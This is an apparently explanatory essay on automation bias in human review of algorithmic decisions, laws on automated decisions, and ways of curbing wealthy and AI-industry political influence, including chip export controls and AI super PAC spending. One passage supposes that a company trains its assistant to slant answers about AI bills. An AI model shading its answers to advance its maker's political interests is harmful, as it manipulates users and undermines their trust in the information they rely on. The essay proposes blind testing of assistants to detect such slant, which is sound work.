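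Recruiters working without the recommendations produced lists that treated men and women more equally than the system's lists did. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves. This suggests that seeing the computer's answer first does less harm when people go on to do their own search.

The recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on the industry and how hard the job was to fill, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of vacancies in each group. The database also hid candidates' names, photos and gender, which gave the recruiters less opportunity to discriminate than most employers have.

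Still, their job was very different from the loan reviewer's. They looked at an average of 106 CVs per vacancy and could contact people the system had left out. The loan reviewer sees only the people the system has marked for rejection, and he can't change the data or the cutoff.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a system that helps child welfare staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. It predicts how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years. Green cites an evaluation that found staff overrode many of the system's errors, even though the county's rules required a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override. Perhaps the staff did better than most reviewers because they knew things about the families that the prediction didn't take into account.

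### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. A company can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

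The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a company could employ someone to approve whatever the computer recommends. European data protection authorities have said that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. But as Green notes, the policies that call for meaningful review don't set a standard for when review is good enough.

In a German case, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind that information. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the details secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

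The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Case C‑634/21* (2023) that calculating a credit score can itself be the decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the Court reasoned, the credit agency wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

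As a result of the ruling, Article 22 prohibits this kind of scoring unless an exception applies. The law now covers a step that comes before the final decision.

The ruling's reach depends on how heavily lenders rely on the score, which Verfassungsblog (2023) describes as a factual finding. Suppose an outside agency had supplied the scores in the earlier example. The bank rejected 96% of the people below its cutoff, which is probably "almost all". If it had rejected only 60%, the agency would have a much better argument that the score wasn't the decision. Lenders and agencies therefore have a reason to show that human reviewers consider other information. They might do this by improving the review, or just by documenting it better.

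The ruling also applies to the score but not the cutoff. An agency could explain exactly why the nurse scored 590, but the bank would still have decided that 590 wasn't enough.

An EU proposal to amend the GDPR and several other laws was still pending on 1 July 2026, after disagreement delayed a vote planned for 29 June, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used for hiring or credit scoring. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also applies when a human makes the final decision, and it specifically mentions automation bias.

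Courts may find it hard to tell whether automation bias has affected a decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the human overseer has to protect people's fundamental rights as well as check the system's accuracy. In hiring, that means applying EU discrimination law, which depends heavily on context. If nobody can say what an unbiased overseer would have decided, it is hard to prove that the system influenced the actual overseer too much.

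These requirements haven't taken effect yet. EU amendments that delay several parts of the Act came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring systems, will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

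### Hiring in New York and health insurance in California

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias and to publish the results. But GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates in new test* reports exemptions if humans are still involved, so human involvement can let employers avoid these requirements.

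Employers could also judge for themselves whether the law covered them, a problem Lucas Wright and colleagues examined in the 2024 study *Null Compliance*. An employer could decide that its recruiters had enough influence over the result for the law not to apply, and publish nothing. Outsiders would then struggle to tell whether the employer had a good reason, had misjudged the law or didn't use such a tool at all.

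This is close to regulatory arbitrage. Suppose a tool ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter interviews the top 20. If the recruiter's role takes the tool outside the law, nobody has to check whether the ranking is biased, although it has already eliminated 980 people. Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that the recruiter wouldn't reliably correct such a bias.

Even employers that accept that the law covers them have some leeway. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave much of the method to the auditor, and that an audit can exclude some historical data if it discloses the exclusion.

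California's Senate Bill 1120 is stricter about who reviews the decision. Since January 2025, insurers have not been allowed to deny, delay or change care on the basis of AI alone. A licensed physician or other qualified health professional has to review the case and decide whether the care is medically necessary (Brown and Grimm, *Healthcare AI 2025*, 2025). In 2024, the year before the law took effect, insurers denied about a quarter of health insurance claims in the state (West Hawaii Today, *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance*, 2025).

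An insurer therefore can't satisfy the law with a clerk who approves every automated decision. It could still give its doctors very little time for each review, or have its system flag more claims for possible denial. But insurers must also periodically review the outcomes of AI-driven decisions, and wilful violations can lead to significant penalties, according to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*.

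There seems to be no published evidence yet on whether the law has reduced wrongful denials. A good evaluation would compare how denials and successful appeals changed after January 2025 with how they changed in similar states. It would also need to count denials for reasons other than medical necessity, such as missing paperwork, in case insurers have started using those reasons more often.

### Approving the cutoff

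The most direct way to limit the power of a cutoff is to require approval before anyone changes it. Green proposes a broader requirement for government algorithms. Before using one, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and get public approval.

An independent committee could approve each of the bank's new cutoffs. The bank could avoid this review by leaving the cutoff at 600 and changing the formula so that more people score below it. The committee should therefore run the old and new versions of the whole system on the same 10,000 past applications and compare how many people each one rejects. Using the same applications matters because rejections could also rise if weaker applicants started to apply.

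If many borrowers suddenly stop repaying, a bank that has to wait three months for approval of a new cutoff could lose a lot of money. The committee could let the bank make an emergency change that expires unless the committee approves it. A public agency could also publish its cutoff, but a bank might worry that publishing its own would help applicants learn how to get just above it.

### Checking the reviewers

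Recording how often reviewers reverse recommendations takes almost no effort, because the software can count reversals. A rate close to zero, or a sudden fall, is a good reason to look more closely. The bank should keep counting for years, since reviewers' habits can change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back.

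A minimum reversal rate would be a mistake. If a regulator required 10%, the bank's reviewers would have to reverse 180 more of the 3,000 recommendations, and they could do that by picking files at random. Green notes that some official guidance already moves toward such a minimum, because it treats a decision as automated if reviewers agree with the computer too often.

The bank would do better to test whether reviewers notice mistakes. It could mix 50 files with known errors into their normal work and count how many they catch. At ten minutes a file, that would take about eight hours of reviewing, plus time to prepare the files. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

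Reviewers should also check some cases that the system didn't flag. Suppose they check a random 200 of the 7,000 applications it recommended approving and find mistakes in ten. That suggests about 350 mistakes among all the approvals, though the true number could easily be from 140 to 560. The check would take about 33 hours. Such checks matter more in child welfare, where an unflagged case may involve a child in danger, than at a bank that has made a few bad loans.

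Finding out how many people the bank wrongly rejects is much more expensive, because it would have to lend to some of them. If it made 100 loans of €10,000 to randomly chosen rejected applicants and 20 never repaid anything, it would lose €200,000. A bank might still do this occasionally with smaller loans, since it could also find customers it had been wrongly turning away.

### Time to disagree and a right to appeal

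Requiring a minimum time per case would make review more expensive but might not make it better. If the bank's reviewers spent ten minutes on each of the 3,000 files instead of three, the work would take 500 hours instead of 150. Some reviewers might use the extra seven minutes to read the file, and others might wait before clicking.

Extra time would help more if disagreeing took no more effort than agreeing. The bank could ask for a one-sentence reason either way and drop the manager's approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends that overriding the system should not harm a reviewer's career, as it could when an employer judges reviewers by how many cases they finish. These changes would also make careless or prejudiced reversals easier, so a manager would still need to check a sample of them afterwards.

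A right to appeal can correct mistakes that the reviewer missed, but it puts the burden on the people the decision went against. Green notes that many of them won't have the knowledge or means to appeal. Suppose 300 of the bank's 2,880 rejections were mistakes. If a tenth of those 300 applicants appealed and all of them won, the bank would correct 30 mistakes and leave 270.

Appeals can help more people if the bank records why they succeed. The nurse could explain that she had moved for work, and someone who hadn't seen the computer's recommendation could approve her loan. If 20 other people on short contracts won for the same reason, the bank would know that its system was treating moving for work, a normal part of their jobs, as a sign of risk. It could then change the data it uses, which would also help applicants who never appealed.

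## Reducing the resources behind influence

A bank that needs approval to change its cutoff can change its scoring formula instead, and a property developer who can't donate can hire a lobbyist. Both can switch because they still have their money, data and staff. A government could instead try to reduce those resources, for example by taxing a fortune, splitting up a company or limiting who can buy computer chips. By contrast, La Raja and Schaffner take the amount of political money as given when they advise building "canals, not dams".

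### Closing a channel or cutting the budget

Suppose the developer has ten equally effective channels, and her influence through each grows with the square root of what she spends on it. She splits her $100,000 equally among them. If the state closes one, she spreads the $10,000 she was spending on it over the other nine and loses only about 5% of her influence. If the state leaves all ten open but halves her budget, she loses 29%.

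When she had only contributions and lobbying, a ban on contributions reduced her influence by 40%, a larger loss than if her budget had been halved. Under the square-root assumption, closing a channel has the same effect as cutting her budget by the share she spent on that channel. She had put 64% of her money into contributions, so banning them was equivalent to taking away $64,000. Halving her budget reduces her influence more than closing channels does, unless she spent more than half of her money on the closed channels.

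The comparison also depends on how quickly returns diminish. In the last column below, influence grows with spending to the power 0.9, so returns hardly diminish.

| Restriction | Influence lost, square-root returns | Influence lost, nearly constant returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close one of ten equal channels | 5% | 1% |
| Close five of ten equal channels | 29% | 7% |
| Close a channel that took 64% of spending | 40% | 10% |
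| Halve the budget | 29% | 46% |

With nearly constant returns, only a smaller budget hurts her much.

However, her $100,000 budget is only 0.5% of her $20 million fortune. If the state took half the fortune, she could still afford to spend $100,000 on the zoning change and would have the same reason to do it. A small trade association would have to cut back much sooner. Taking a little from a very large fortune may therefore not reduce its owner's influence at all, unless she sets aside a fixed share of her wealth for politics.

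Resources can also bring influence without being spent. An official may avoid annoying a wealthy developer because she could fund his opponent next year, even if she never does. Closing one channel does little to reduce that threat while she has many others, but greatly reducing her wealth would weaken it.

### The political case for limiting private power

The political scientist Jeffrey Winters distinguishes wealth power from participation power, such as the power to vote. He told Democracy Now! in 2026 that both operate in the American system, so giving everyone a vote doesn't cancel the power of the rich. Very rich people disagree about most political questions, but Winters thinks most of them have used their money to defend their wealth.

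Forbath and Fishkin, in *Constitutional Political Economy for a Democracy, Not an Oligarchy*, argue that the American Constitution obliges legislators to restrain oligarchy, keep a broad middle class open to everyone and include people of all races in the economy, because a republic can't last otherwise. They especially admire the Radical Republicans, who wanted to give formerly enslaved people land and schools as well as votes after the Civil War. The Radicals thought that votes and civil rights alone wouldn't turn a plantation oligarchy into a democracy.

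Forbath and Fishkin know that the Supreme Court disagrees with them about redistribution, and they want elected politicians to confront the Court. Their argument gives legislators a reason to reduce large stocks of resources, but courts might strike down a law based on it.

Bagg's *Fighting Power with Power* (2021) relies less on any particular constitution. Bagg worries about state capture, in which public power serves a private or factional interest at the public's expense. Elections and legal rights help prevent capture, but he expects them to fail eventually if private power can grow without limit. He also doesn't want the state to take over all private wealth, because an opposition needs money, newspapers and organisations that the government doesn't control.

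Companies may also capture the officials who are supposed to restrain them. Bagg therefore favours simple, public rules, such as a limit on the size of banks, over rules that leave officials a lot of discretion. In *The Dispersion of Power*, Bagg considers it even more important for ordinary people to organise against the wealthy.

Michael Munger, a political scientist who once had Bagg as a teaching assistant, reviewed that book for the Independent Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. He likes Bagg's emphasis on competition but not his idea that the state should correct imbalances of wealth and power. Munger thinks that if a government can decide who is too rich, everyone with money will fight to control those decisions, and that such a power "cannot not be captured".

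His objection applies most clearly to an agency that judges each company separately. A fixed limit leaves lobbyists less to ask for once it is in force, although they will still fight over its wording and its exemptions.

Liberals also object on grounds of property. A contribution limit restricts only political acts, while a wealth tax also takes money from people who never tried to influence anyone, including money they would have spent on a factory or a hospital. Someone who believes people are entitled to what they earn lawfully will want much better evidence of harm before accepting the tax than the limit.

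Wealth isn't the only resource behind influence. *Avoiding capture*, an admiring review of Bagg's book, suggests that the book's near-exclusive focus on the very wealthy may limit its insights. Bagg's article describes how the American Medical Association got the US health system built around private insurers. A tax on billionaires would hardly have affected an association of doctors, whose strength came from being organised.

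### Breaking up companies

In the early 1930s, a few holding companies controlled most of America's private electricity industry. A holding company exists mainly to own shares in other companies, and investors can stack several holding companies in a pyramid. Suppose an electricity company's shares are worth $100 million. One holding company owns 51% of them, a second owns 51% of the first, and a third owns 51% of the second. Someone who owns 51% of the third controls the electricity company with an investment of about $6.8 million.

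The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 banned the tallest holding-company pyramids and required most groups to shrink to a single connected power system. The companies paid for thousands of telegrams to Congress opposing the bill, many in the names of people who had never agreed to send one. They also fought the law in court until 1946 and lost. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 two decades later. Congress repealed the act in 2005.

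A determined government can therefore break up accumulated resources, but the number of holding companies doesn't measure political influence, because a single regional company can still be very powerful in its own state. FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, admitted in 2021 that it had paid about $60 million to a group controlled by the speaker of the state's House of Representatives. The speaker helped pass a law that made customers pay to rescue two nuclear plants.

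In theory, a break-up can reduce influence even if the new companies have as much money as the old one. Suppose a company spends on influence over a zoning decision until another unit would cost more than the $4,000 it is worth to the company. Like the developer, it spends $100,000 and has 50 units. The state then splits it into two equal companies that both want the zoning change. Each would get half the benefit, so a unit is worth only $2,000 to each, and each would rather the other paid. If officials respond to the two companies' combined spending, the total drops to $25,000 and their influence to 25 units.

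The two companies could get back to 50 units by forming a trade association and sharing the cost. A break-up should therefore reduce influence most when the new companies want different things from the government. This fits Bagg's observation that an industry is more likely to capture its regulator when its members share the same interests.

American antitrust law allows courts to break up a company, but only after finding that it has broken the law. In September 2025, a federal judge who had ruled that Google illegally protected its monopoly in search refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive contracts for its search engine and ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors. Sharing data doesn't reduce the amount Google has, as taking money would, but Google loses some of the advantage of being the only company that has it.

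Two months later, another judge rejected the government's attempt to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp. The judge found that the government, which had sued in 2020, hadn't shown that Meta still had a monopoly now that it was competing with TikTok and YouTube. Meta's political influence wasn't at issue. A company can compete hard for viewers and still have plenty of money for lobbyists, so people worried about influence can't rely on antitrust courts to reduce it.

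Bagg would prefer the law to treat a company's size as a danger in itself and to act before the company can capture anyone. That would affect more companies, including some that grew large because customers liked their products.

### Taxing large fortunes

A wealth tax takes a percentage of what a person owns, including shares she hasn't sold. Under an income tax, a founder whose stake in her company rises by $1 billion generally owes nothing on the gain if she sells no shares.

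A single 5% tax on an owner's fortune would reduce her influence by only about 2.5% under the square-root assumption, even if she always spent the same share of her wealth on politics. A yearly tax does more because its effect builds up. A fortune that earns 5% a year more than triples in 24 years, but with a 2% annual tax it only doubles. That tax also takes roughly two-fifths of each year's return, so critics have good reason to worry that people would save and invest less.

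Owners can respond to a wealth tax by hiding their wealth or moving. In 2022, the economist Marius Brülhart and three colleagues found that when a Swiss canton cut its wealth tax rate by one percentage point, reported wealth rose by at least 43% within six years. People changing canton accounted for about a quarter of the rise and higher house prices for about a fifth. Much of the rest was probably wealth that people had been hiding, since Swiss banks didn't report their customers' holdings to the tax authorities.

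Leaving a country is harder than moving to another canton. Katrine Jakobsen and four other economists estimated that in Sweden and Denmark, raising the top wealth tax rate by one percentage point reduces the number of wealthy residents by about 2% in the long run.

When wealthy people hide their fortunes or move away, the treasury loses revenue, but they can still spend the money on politics. A billionaire who moves from California to Florida, for example, can no longer vote in California but can still fund campaigns there. An evaluation that relied on reported wealth would therefore overstate how much influence the tax had removed.

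The Hoover Institution's *CA Decides* highlights nine European countries that repealed their wealth taxes, partly because the revenue didn't justify the cost of administering them. That is a serious problem for a tax meant to pay for hospitals, but a tax meant to reduce influence could succeed without raising much money, unless revenue was low because owners were hiding their wealth.

People can't avoid a one-time tax by moving if it is based on where they lived on a past date. California's proposed billionaire tax, which voters rejected in November 2026, would have applied to people who lived in the state on 1 January of that year. But its sponsors had announced it the previous autumn, so anyone who acted quickly could have left before that date.

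### Giving other people something to spend

A government can also leave large fortunes alone and give everyone else more money to spend on politics. Since 2017, Seattle has offered residents four $25 vouchers for each city election, which they can give to candidates who accept limits on fundraising and spending.

In the earlier example, a residents' association gave $25,000 to campaigns and had 20 units of influence, against the developer's 50. If 750 residents who agreed with the association gave all their vouchers to the same candidates, they would add $75,000. This would double the residents' influence to 40 units and shrink the developer's lead from 30 units to 10. The developer would have no blocked money to move, although she might decide to spend more.

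The economists Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen compared Seattle with other cities and found that the vouchers increased total contributions by about half and the number of donors by about 350%. More candidates ran too. Most residents don't use their vouchers, though, and the scheme can't limit what outside groups spend. In 2019, Amazon gave about $1.5 million to a business group that supported its preferred city council candidates, while the property tax that funded the vouchers raised only about $3 million a year.

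Most of the candidates the business group supported lost. The vouchers may not have been Amazon's reason for giving so much, because the company had also been fighting the council over a tax on large employers.

### Renting a stock instead of owning it

A restriction on owning a resource, such as the computing power behind AI, may fail if people can rent it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

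The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, responded with versions for China with slower connections but about the same computing speed, and these stayed legal for a year. Smugglers brought in other chips. Chinese companies could also rent time on chips in foreign data centres, which was mostly legal because the chips never went to China.

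ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated how much computing power Chinese companies could use from each source, measured in equivalents of the H100, a powerful Nvidia chip.

| Source | Estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
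| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |

Rented chips made up more than a third of the total. We can't tell how much of that renting the controls caused, because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without them, and a company with customers in Southeast Asia might have rented chips there anyway. But some of the renting clearly was rerouting. According to *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 report in the Chinese magazine Caijing, many companies had settled on training their models abroad and running them, which takes less computing power, at home.

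*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the export controls were based on the assumption that restricted companies couldn't get equivalent computing power through the cloud, but did nothing to stop them. BIS (2026), the American export-control agency, says a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 should stop companies from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries.

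Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the licence requirement by dividing the chips among connected buildings. Renting through a foreign subsidiary doesn't exempt a Chinese company either, because the rule applies according to where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Data centres that already provide this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

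The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies. But a Chinese company might still rent chips from several unconnected data centres that each stay below the threshold. This would work poorly for training a large model, which needs thousands of chips working closely together.

Chinese companies began reacting before the rule came out. A week earlier, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that some were trying to reserve foreign computing power because they expected tighter restrictions, and that traders were stockpiling smuggled chips. The week the government announced the rule, Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, dropped a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps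 $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

If Moonshot had been able to buy those chips and install them in Beijing, it would still have them. The earlier controls had pushed it towards renting, which the United States could stop within days. So a restriction that sends people to another channel can still leave them more exposed to the next restriction.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the government may have left cloud access open deliberately. This access let officials see what Chinese technology companies were doing, kept customers for American firms and preserved leverage for later. The new rule uses some of that leverage. If Chinese companies replace rented chips with smuggled ones, American officials will also see less of what those companies do.

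How much computing power these companies lose will depend on their alternatives. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's biggest AI chip maker, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That limits how quickly Chinese chips can replace the rented ones, but the rule is too new for anyone to measure its effect.

### When owners use a stock to protect it

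Anyone who wants to reduce a stock of resources has to do it while its owners still have it. California's billionaire tax, Proposition 40, would have taken 5% of the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, mainly to pay for healthcare. Mehta (2026) reports in *Controversial Billionaire Tax Will Appear on November Ballot in California* that a union spent $31 million collecting enough signatures to put the tax on the ballot.

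Technology billionaires responded to California's proposed billionaire tax with two ballot measures of their own. One, Proposition 42, bans new taxes on personal property such as financial assets, business holdings and intellectual property. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that 52% of voters rejected the tax and that a narrow majority approved the ban, which state legislators can't override. This left the billionaires better protected from new taxes than they were before the tax was proposed.

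A committee that opposed the tax and supported the ban raised more than $333 million, about what the tax would have taken from a single fortune of $6.7 billion. Anyone with a larger fortune could have paid for the whole campaign alone and still saved money by defeating the tax.

Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026) report in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* that billionaires were the main funders of the campaign for the ban, giving $159 million, but that advertisements presented the ban to voters as protection for their pensions and retirement accounts. Police and firefighters' organisations supported the ban.

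Money may not have decided the vote. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, also opposed the tax, and critics warned that billionaires would leave and take their income tax payments with them. Nearly half the voters supported it even though its opponents outspent its supporters by ten to one. The same voters extended a higher tax on individual incomes above $371,000. After much cheaper campaigns, voters in Washington State kept a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and voters in Colorado approved higher rates for the rich. The rich may fight hardest against taxes on their accumulated wealth, or voters may find income taxes fairer.

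California couldn't have capped the donations because the Supreme Court struck down limits on gifts to ballot-measure committees in 1981, reasoning that donors can't get favours from a measure as they can from a politician. Elsewhere, a government might be able to restrict campaign spending for a short time and reduce the resources behind influence while their owners have fewer ways to resist. Even a restriction that the owners would eventually get round could last long enough to do this.

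Wealthy owners do sometimes lose political fights over their wealth. In *Oligarchy and Democracy*, Winters (2011) describes how rich Americans got the top rate of income tax cut from more than 70% to 25% in the 1920s. The rate then rose to 63% in 1932 and 94% in 1944, because the Depression and the war weakened the rich and increased the government's need for money. Congress broke up the pyramids of electricity holding companies in the same period. If large fortunes shrink during crises, reformers would benefit from having a law drafted before the next one.

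A law also needs people to enforce it after the crisis has passed. In 1973, President Nixon put a tax lawyer, Donald Alexander, in charge of the federal tax service. According to Prospect's review of Winters's latest book, Alexander quashed all but one of 483 criminal tax cases against very rich Americans in less than four years. Tax rates stayed the same, but the rich had less reason to fear prosecution if they didn't pay.

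Supporters of California's tax have talked about trying again in 2028. They would also have to persuade voters to undo Proposition 42, and the people they want to tax will still have the money to oppose them.

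## Planning a restriction on AI companies' political influence

Suppose an American legislator worries that AI companies have too much say over the laws that govern them. She proposes a cap of $5,000 a year on what any company, executive or major investor in the AI industry can give to a super PAC. The courts wouldn't allow this today, so assume the law has changed. To judge whether the cap would reduce the companies' influence, she needs to know what other channels they have.

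### What the election money bought

*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. Most of the money came from two rival networks. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard for AI. Its biggest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million.

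The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network's super PACs $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic has given the nonprofit money on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

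Anastasakos (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* that Meta put $65 million into the midterms but had taken back $25 million by mid-October. CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026) found that Google, Meta and other technology interests gave at least 20% of the money that went to outside groups in California's legislative races.

The super PACs' spending won them little. The most they spent on a competitive general election was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". In a New York primary, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost, but Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general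 election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

Election results can't show whether the money frightened other politicians. A legislator who saw $8 million spent to defeat Bores might decide not to write an AI bill, and no filing would record that decision. Some politicians weren't frightened, such as Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who attacked AI super PACs in his campaign and won a state senate seat, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

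### Lobbying and access to officials

Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) counted $41.8 million in federal lobbying by 11 large technology companies and their trade associations in the first half of 2026, up 10% from a year earlier. Meta spent the most, including nearly $6 million in the second quarter. The newer AI companies spend less, but their lobbying is growing fast. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter, up from $360,000 a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1 million, up from $560,000.

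One of the main issues is whether federal law should override state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order meant to stop states from regulating AI. It put David Sacks, a technology investor working in the administration, in charge of organising a task force to challenge state laws in court. Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* attributes the order to the industry's lobbying. But the administration had already made its economic programme depend on AI, so it might have issued the order without the lobbying.

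A federal override of state AI laws would also change how useful the other channels of influence are. If Congress alone could regulate AI, companies would have 535 legislators to persuade instead of thousands across 50 states. Money now going into California's legislative races would be more useful in Washington.

People also move between the industry and the government. Sacks and his firm still control more than 400 investments in AI-related companies, according to Issue One. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Andreessen sit on a White House advisory council on AI. OpenAI hired a former Army secretary two months after he resigned from the Pentagon, Fortune reported in November 2026.

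According to Issue One, the White House stepped in so that Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company, wouldn't have to testify at a Senate hearing on child safety in July 2026. This may be the clearest favour on record, but nobody can tell which channel of influence produced it. The two companies paid for 197 lobbyists between them that spring, and each had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration, according to the Brennan Center. The legislator's cap wouldn't have affected the lobbying or the donations.

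### Channels that leave few records

Companies can also pay for research and advocacy. Public First Action has announced a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Most such spending is harder to trace. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no record of direct spending on federal elections by Innovation Council Action, a pro-Trump nonprofit. Nonprofits of this type can keep their donors secret, and they don't have to disclose how much they raised and spent until their yearly tax filing. Technology companies also fund universities, charities and media, but the public can't easily find out how much of that funding is meant to affect policy.

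Two further channels require no political spending. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) write in *The Digital Gorilla* that government agencies increasingly rely on AI to write, interpret and carry out policy. An agency that couldn't work without one company's model would find it hard to refuse that company a favour. A company could also train its assistant to describe an AI bill unfavourably to everyone who asked about it. *The Digital Gorilla* offers a theory of this kind of power but doesn't document a company using it to change a law, so the legislator should record both channels as potential rather than existing influence.

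### Recording a baseline

Before the cap starts, an evaluator needs figures for every channel, collected by a method that won't change. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same companies in that quarter total $4.4 million. Using Issue One's count before the cap and POGO's afterwards would therefore show a 38% rise even if the companies' spending hadn't changed.

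Counts of election money differ even more. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies and wealthy people in the industry had given more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits by September, over twice what the super PACs spent on congressional races. Some of the rest was still unspent. An evaluator can count gifts or spending but shouldn't compare one with the other.

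Spending was already falling without a cap. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million of the $34 million it had available for the general election. If disappointed donors also gave less at the next election, a simple before-and-after comparison would make the whole fall look like an effect of the cap. If the cap didn't cover the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC was the model for the AI ones, she could compare AI donors with cryptocurrency donors. Cryptocurrency donors may change their plans for their own reasons, but this comparison would still be better than none.

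Influence that can't be measured in money needs a different kind of record. She could ask for a public list of officials who come from AI companies or leave to join them, and have each agency report how long it would take to replace its main AI supplier. Each month, independent testers could ask every major assistant the same questions about pending bills. Reviewers who didn't know which company made each assistant would then rate the answers for slant.

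### Where the money would go next

Much of the blocked money would belong to individuals. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans together gave $75 million. People like them have little reason to hire their own lobbyists when their companies already do, and could more easily give to a nonprofit that runs advertisements about AI policy. Citation Needed, which tracks the industry's political spending, describes networks that already move money between linked committees and nonprofits in ways that hide its source.

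| Next channel | Compared with super PACs | Main obstacle | Public record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit advocacy | Slower, and doesn't target one race as directly | Elections can't be most of its work | Yearly totals, but no donors |
| Registered lobbying | Probably better for the details of a bill | Officials have limited time for meetings | Totals every quarter |
| State elections | Better if states can still regulate AI | Many states, each with its own rules | Varies by state |
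| Hiring former officials | Gives access, but few votes | Few suitable people | Mostly news reports |
| Assistants' answers | Unknown | Users may notice and switch | None |

Nonprofit advocacy is probably the next-best channel for these donors. It may be somewhat weaker than a super PAC, but it isn't much more expensive and is far better hidden. Super PAC records also have gaps. Campaign Legal Center alleges that two of Leading the Future's super PACs concealed who was really making the advertisements by sending more than 90% of their spending to two companies registered in Delaware on the same day (Bloomberg Government, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*, 2026).

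### Choosing what to restrict

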